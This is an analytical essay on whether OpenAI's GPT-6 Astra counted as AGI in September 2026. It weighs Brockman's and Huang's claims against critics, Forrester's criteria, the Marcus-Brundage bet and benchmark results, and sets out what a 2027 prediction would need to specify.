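AI has already had some large effects. In its first weeks of use in a cybersecurity project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic. Fixing flaws has now replaced finding them as the slow part of defending computer systems. The model didn't need good long-term memory or social skills to cause this change.

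Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the work of developing AI while people set directions and judge results. It expects that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a hundredfold to thousandfold gain per person. By Amdahl's law, people could do at most 1% of the old work at their old speed for a hundredfold gain, and at most 0.1% for a thousandfold gain, so the prediction is more ambitious than it sounds. But even a tenfold gain, which leaves people with up to 10% of the work, would transform most office work.

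The physical world and human institutions would limit the effects of even full automation. Anthropic points out that more intelligence doesn't let anyone observe the effects of decades of use of a drug any sooner, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. A superhuman research system might therefore change software within months but take many years to change medicine.

For these reasons, the date of AGI may be the wrong thing to watch. Anthropic's safety policy already uses a different trigger, which doesn't depend on whether a system is general. Cotra explains that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" depends on whether overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research, and whether automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.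 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Full generality still matters for some questions, such as whether employers will need people at all. But governments that wait for it before preparing could miss the period when AI research speeds up most. They would learn more from regular figures on how much research AI leads, how often people have to step in, and how fast models improve for a given amount of computing power. OpenAI has again proposed that AI companies publish such figures, EconoTimes reports. Companies now choose which figures to release and define them differently, so nobody can combine Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% into a single measure of how close AI is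 to building its own successor.

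## Whether AGI had already arrived in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed AGI had arrived. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said so without hedging. Astra meets a few of the criteria people use for AGI. It fails the ones that require doing whole jobs or retaining what it learns, and many others have no published results.

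### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman gave his personal opinion but did not formally declare that AGI had arrived. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying, "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," and reports that he also said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) repeats a blunter remark of his from the Washington Post, "I think we're there," though he left readers to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

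When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The main text of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't call the model AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman was also vague about which model qualified as AGI, saying he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people’s AGI threshold".

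Brockman emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer. Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs offer no way to build one. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle operate any program a person can. This makes the model more general because it can attempt a wider range of tasks, but it may not do them well. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark that gives partial credit.

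Huang's post on 6 September began "AGI has arrived" and didn't define the term. In March he had accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition of AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said "I think we’ve achieved AGI", then pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to keep its value. Fortune (2026) notes that few researchers accept this test, because building such a company might not take the full range of human abilities. In August, according to TechSpot (2026), Huang told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

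Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The objection to Huang is fair, since nobody can check a claim that has no threshold. It applies only partly to Brockman, who pointed to computer use and to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't specify how much of either would amount to AGI.

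Most of the people and companies in this dispute have something to gain. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a valuation above $852 billion, according to Information Age. It trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Marcus is a well-known sceptic with a public bet on the outcome, and the consultancy Forrester ends its verdict by offering clients a guidance session. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the evidence wrong, and the scores from ARC Prize's own tests of Astra don't depend on who cites them.

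### What researchers found missing

Ben Goertzel's complaint that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself is a strange objection to calling it AGI, because a system that could do everything he can would easily pass a test based on typical adults. His complaint matters only if he can do things that Astra can't, and he thinks it lacks creativity. The launch results are some evidence against him. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI says Astra "helped" with the first result, so it's unclear how many of the ideas were the model's own.

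Joscha Bach wants a system that learns better than people from less reading, a standard that no human would meet. In Musser's article he also objects to the computing power that models spend on simple queries, and ARC Prize's figures support that objection. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses during one ARC-AGI-3 game would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity, while Astra's best run cost roughly $340 a game. The comparison is unfair to Astra, because $340 is a commercial price that covers much more than electricity, but it is about half a million times the cost of the player's energy.

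Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since even the improved GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't fully consistent in November on the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam. Whether such lapses count against AGI depends on the criterion. Google DeepMind's grid requires success on most tasks, while Shane Legg's minimal AGI requires success on every task that people can typically do.

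The economist Basil Halperin also thinks AGI hasn't arrived. He had asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Halperin used GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, so the test is poor evidence about Astra, whose main improvement was in using a computer. Halperin also argues from interest rates. If investors expected AI to add several percentage points to economic growth, he would expect interest rates after inflation to rise by about as much, but Astra's release barely moved them. However, interest rates reflect investors' expectations, and investors could be underestimating Astra or correctly expecting a capable system to spread slowly.

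The most important disagreement is about memory. When Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI would need to learn continuously, he said it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as it learns from its user and adapts to what they need. That is a reasonable test, and Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work in OpenAI's coding agent. But Forrester, which calls Astra AGI, finds that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague would. If so, Astra doesn't meet Brockman's test.

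### The case for "barely competent" AGI

Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, thirteen months before Astra's release, so it can't have written them to fit the model. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own in many fields, picks up new skills, works with people and other machines, and makes its own tools. It expected AGI to develop in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. It expected the competent stage to arrive between 2026 and 2030.

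A system at the competent stage works within one domain under close supervision. It carries out related tasks over several days, notices gaps in its own knowledge without reliably filling them, and improves its work by using its memory and criticizing itself. Forrester gave Astra these marks:

| Ability | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Building tools | clearly present, because Astra wrote its own software libraries to solve unfamiliar games |
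| Learning | just sufficient, because what it learns is lost when the session ends |
| Collaborating | weak, because it can clarify a user's goals but not reliably |

The competent stage doesn't meet the definition of AGI it belongs to. The definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains, but software can reach the competent stage while working in only one domain under close supervision. An AI coding assistant that worked for days with a programmer supervising might qualify, though most people would call it a narrow tool. The stage's name is also easy to confuse with the much stricter Competent level on Google DeepMind's grid.

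Forrester mentions the libraries Astra wrote together with its 62.7% in the standard harness, but according to ARC Prize, Astra wrote them in a separate harness that let it run code. In the standard harness, it invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves, which is still impressive but isn't a software tool.

### Marcus's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Marcus published a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, on how many of ten tasks AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms and divides the tasks into three levels of difficulty.

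| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions; answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the New York Times, without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it |
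| Experts | write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient people | write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Early forecasts on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

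Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence. This is largely true of the hardest four, since hardly anyone can write a Pulitzer-caliber book, let alone also make a Nobel-caliber discovery. To do eight tasks, an AI has to do at least two of those four. It could skip the books and screenplays if it did everything else, including the discoveries and checkable proofs, where AI has made some of its most striking progress. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October came with a version that a computer can check, though the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery. Following a film without making anything up could turn out to be harder for an AI than the discoveries or proofs.

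The same article accuses Marcus of shifting from the ten-domain definition of AGI, which he helped write, to the ten tasks. The dates don't support this, because the tasks came about ten months before the definition. Marcus does use two standards that could give different answers. Roytburg presents the tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, but very few such adults could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

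The bet is better suited to confirming AGI than to ruling it out. Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but they don't claim that failure would show its absence, and every individual person would fail too. In his first comments on Astra, reproduced in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called the model "pretty impressive" and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it is close to succeeding at the video-game task, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and much simpler than most commercial ones.

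### Astra against each criterion

The verdicts below use evidence on Astra itself where it exists. Several "not met" verdicts are inferences from related tests, because nobody has run the exact test the criterion describes.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's grid, or general in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense | Met | language models of 2023 already qualified |
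| ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter | Met | 99.9%, in fewer moves than people |
| Forrester's competent stage | Met | barely, by its own scoring |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | Not met | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not met | matched freelancers on about 21% of projects |
| Drop-in remote worker | Not met | failed most freelance projects and 95% of tax assignments |
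| LEAP panel's AGI | Not met | must outdo the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, but failed most freelance projects |
| Automated coder | Not met | OpenAI's researchers would give up 40% of their team for agents, not all of it |
| Anthropic's powerful AI | Not met | OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of two to four hours |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Not met | doesn't learn a job over months |
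| Legg's full AGI | Not met | harder than minimal AGI |
| Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's grid | Not measured | the grid has no standard tests |
| 100% on the ten-domain definition | Not measured | latest known score is GPT-5's 57% |
| Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Not measured | no known profile of Astra |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Not measured | impossible to compute exactly |
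| Chollet's learning efficiency across all human skills | Not measured | training data secret, and only games tested |
| Metaculus's "weakly general" AI | Not measured | no known *Montezuma's Revenge* result |
| Metaculus's "general" AI | Not measured | requires building a model car |
| Eight of Marcus's ten tasks | Not measured | the judges haven't ruled |
| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Not measured | no known attempt |
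| $100 billion in profit | Not measured | tests OpenAI's profits, and lapsed in April |

Brockman has the stronger case if AGI means a system that can attempt almost anything or learn something new within one session, but his critics do if it means one that can hold a job. Nobody has tested the model on the full range of human mental abilities, so definitions based on that range can't settle the matter yet, although its poor long-term learning makes a perfect score across the ten domains unlikely.

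People who agree on a definition of AGI can still reach different conclusions if they use different tests. Someone applying OpenAI's charter could conclude that its definition is met because leading models beat professionals at most of the well-specified office tasks in GDPval. The Remote Labor Index leads to the opposite conclusion, and it seems the better guide here because the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, while GDPval gives the AI everything it needs in the instructions. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar objection to earlier claims of AGI, which they say confuse benchmark performance with "real world flexibility".

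Few of these criteria support calling Astra the first AGI. If breadth is enough, ChatGPT qualified years earlier. Forrester would also call Claude Fable AGI in the right harness. On launch day, OpenAI's own comparison showed Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by 65.7 to 61.2, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields, by 65% to 57.2%. Astra was the first to solve ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, but when ARC Prize released the test, it warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

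### What a prediction about 2027 has to specify

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age what OpenAI means by systems "generally smarter than humans": which humans, at which tasks, under which conditions and with which tools. A prediction about 2027 can be judged fairly only if the forecaster answers such questions in advance, by stating five things.

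The threshold affects the verdict most, as the table of verdicts shows. Changing the permitted harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. A cost limit rules out systems that succeed only at a very high cost. The choice of judge can change a result under the same rules. On the Remote Labor Index, an AI judge accepted more than twice as many of Claude Opus 4.8's projects as human evaluators did. A deadline has to be an exact date, because the best score on that index roughly doubled between Astra's release and November.

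Nathan Benaich's prediction for the State of AI Report, "AGI 2027.", and the bet between Marcus and Brundage are at opposite extremes.

| | State of AI Report | Marcus and Brundage |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | none | eight of ten listed tasks |
| Harness | not stated | some tailoring allowed, with about ten person-weeks of effort per task, but not ten completely separate systems |
| Cost | not stated | about $1 million of computing per task |
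| Judge | Benaich | a panel that both men accept |
| Deadline | 2027, with no day given | end of 2027 |

Benaich does not grade his own predictions leniently. He marked last year's ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Lee points out that when a prediction has several conditions, Benaich grades it on all of them, not only the easiest. That rule doesn't help with a prediction that has no conditions, so a hit or a miss in autumn 2027 would tell readers little about AI. Benaich could still fix this by publishing a threshold now. Another prediction on the same list already has one, requiring an autonomous AI team to beat human-led model research "on equal time and compute".

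The bet is much easier to judge, but it still leaves a lot to the judges' discretion. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a screenplay is Oscar-caliber. The cost limit is generous, so an AI that needed $1 million of computing to write an obituary might pass, though it would fail the LEAP panel's limit of five times a person's cost. The judges may also credit AI with a task that nobody has attempted, if they think it was feasible by the deadline. This keeps tasks with no commercial value from being marked "not measured", but the result is then an opinion rather than a test result. The judges can take months to decide, so the outcome may not be known until well into 2028.
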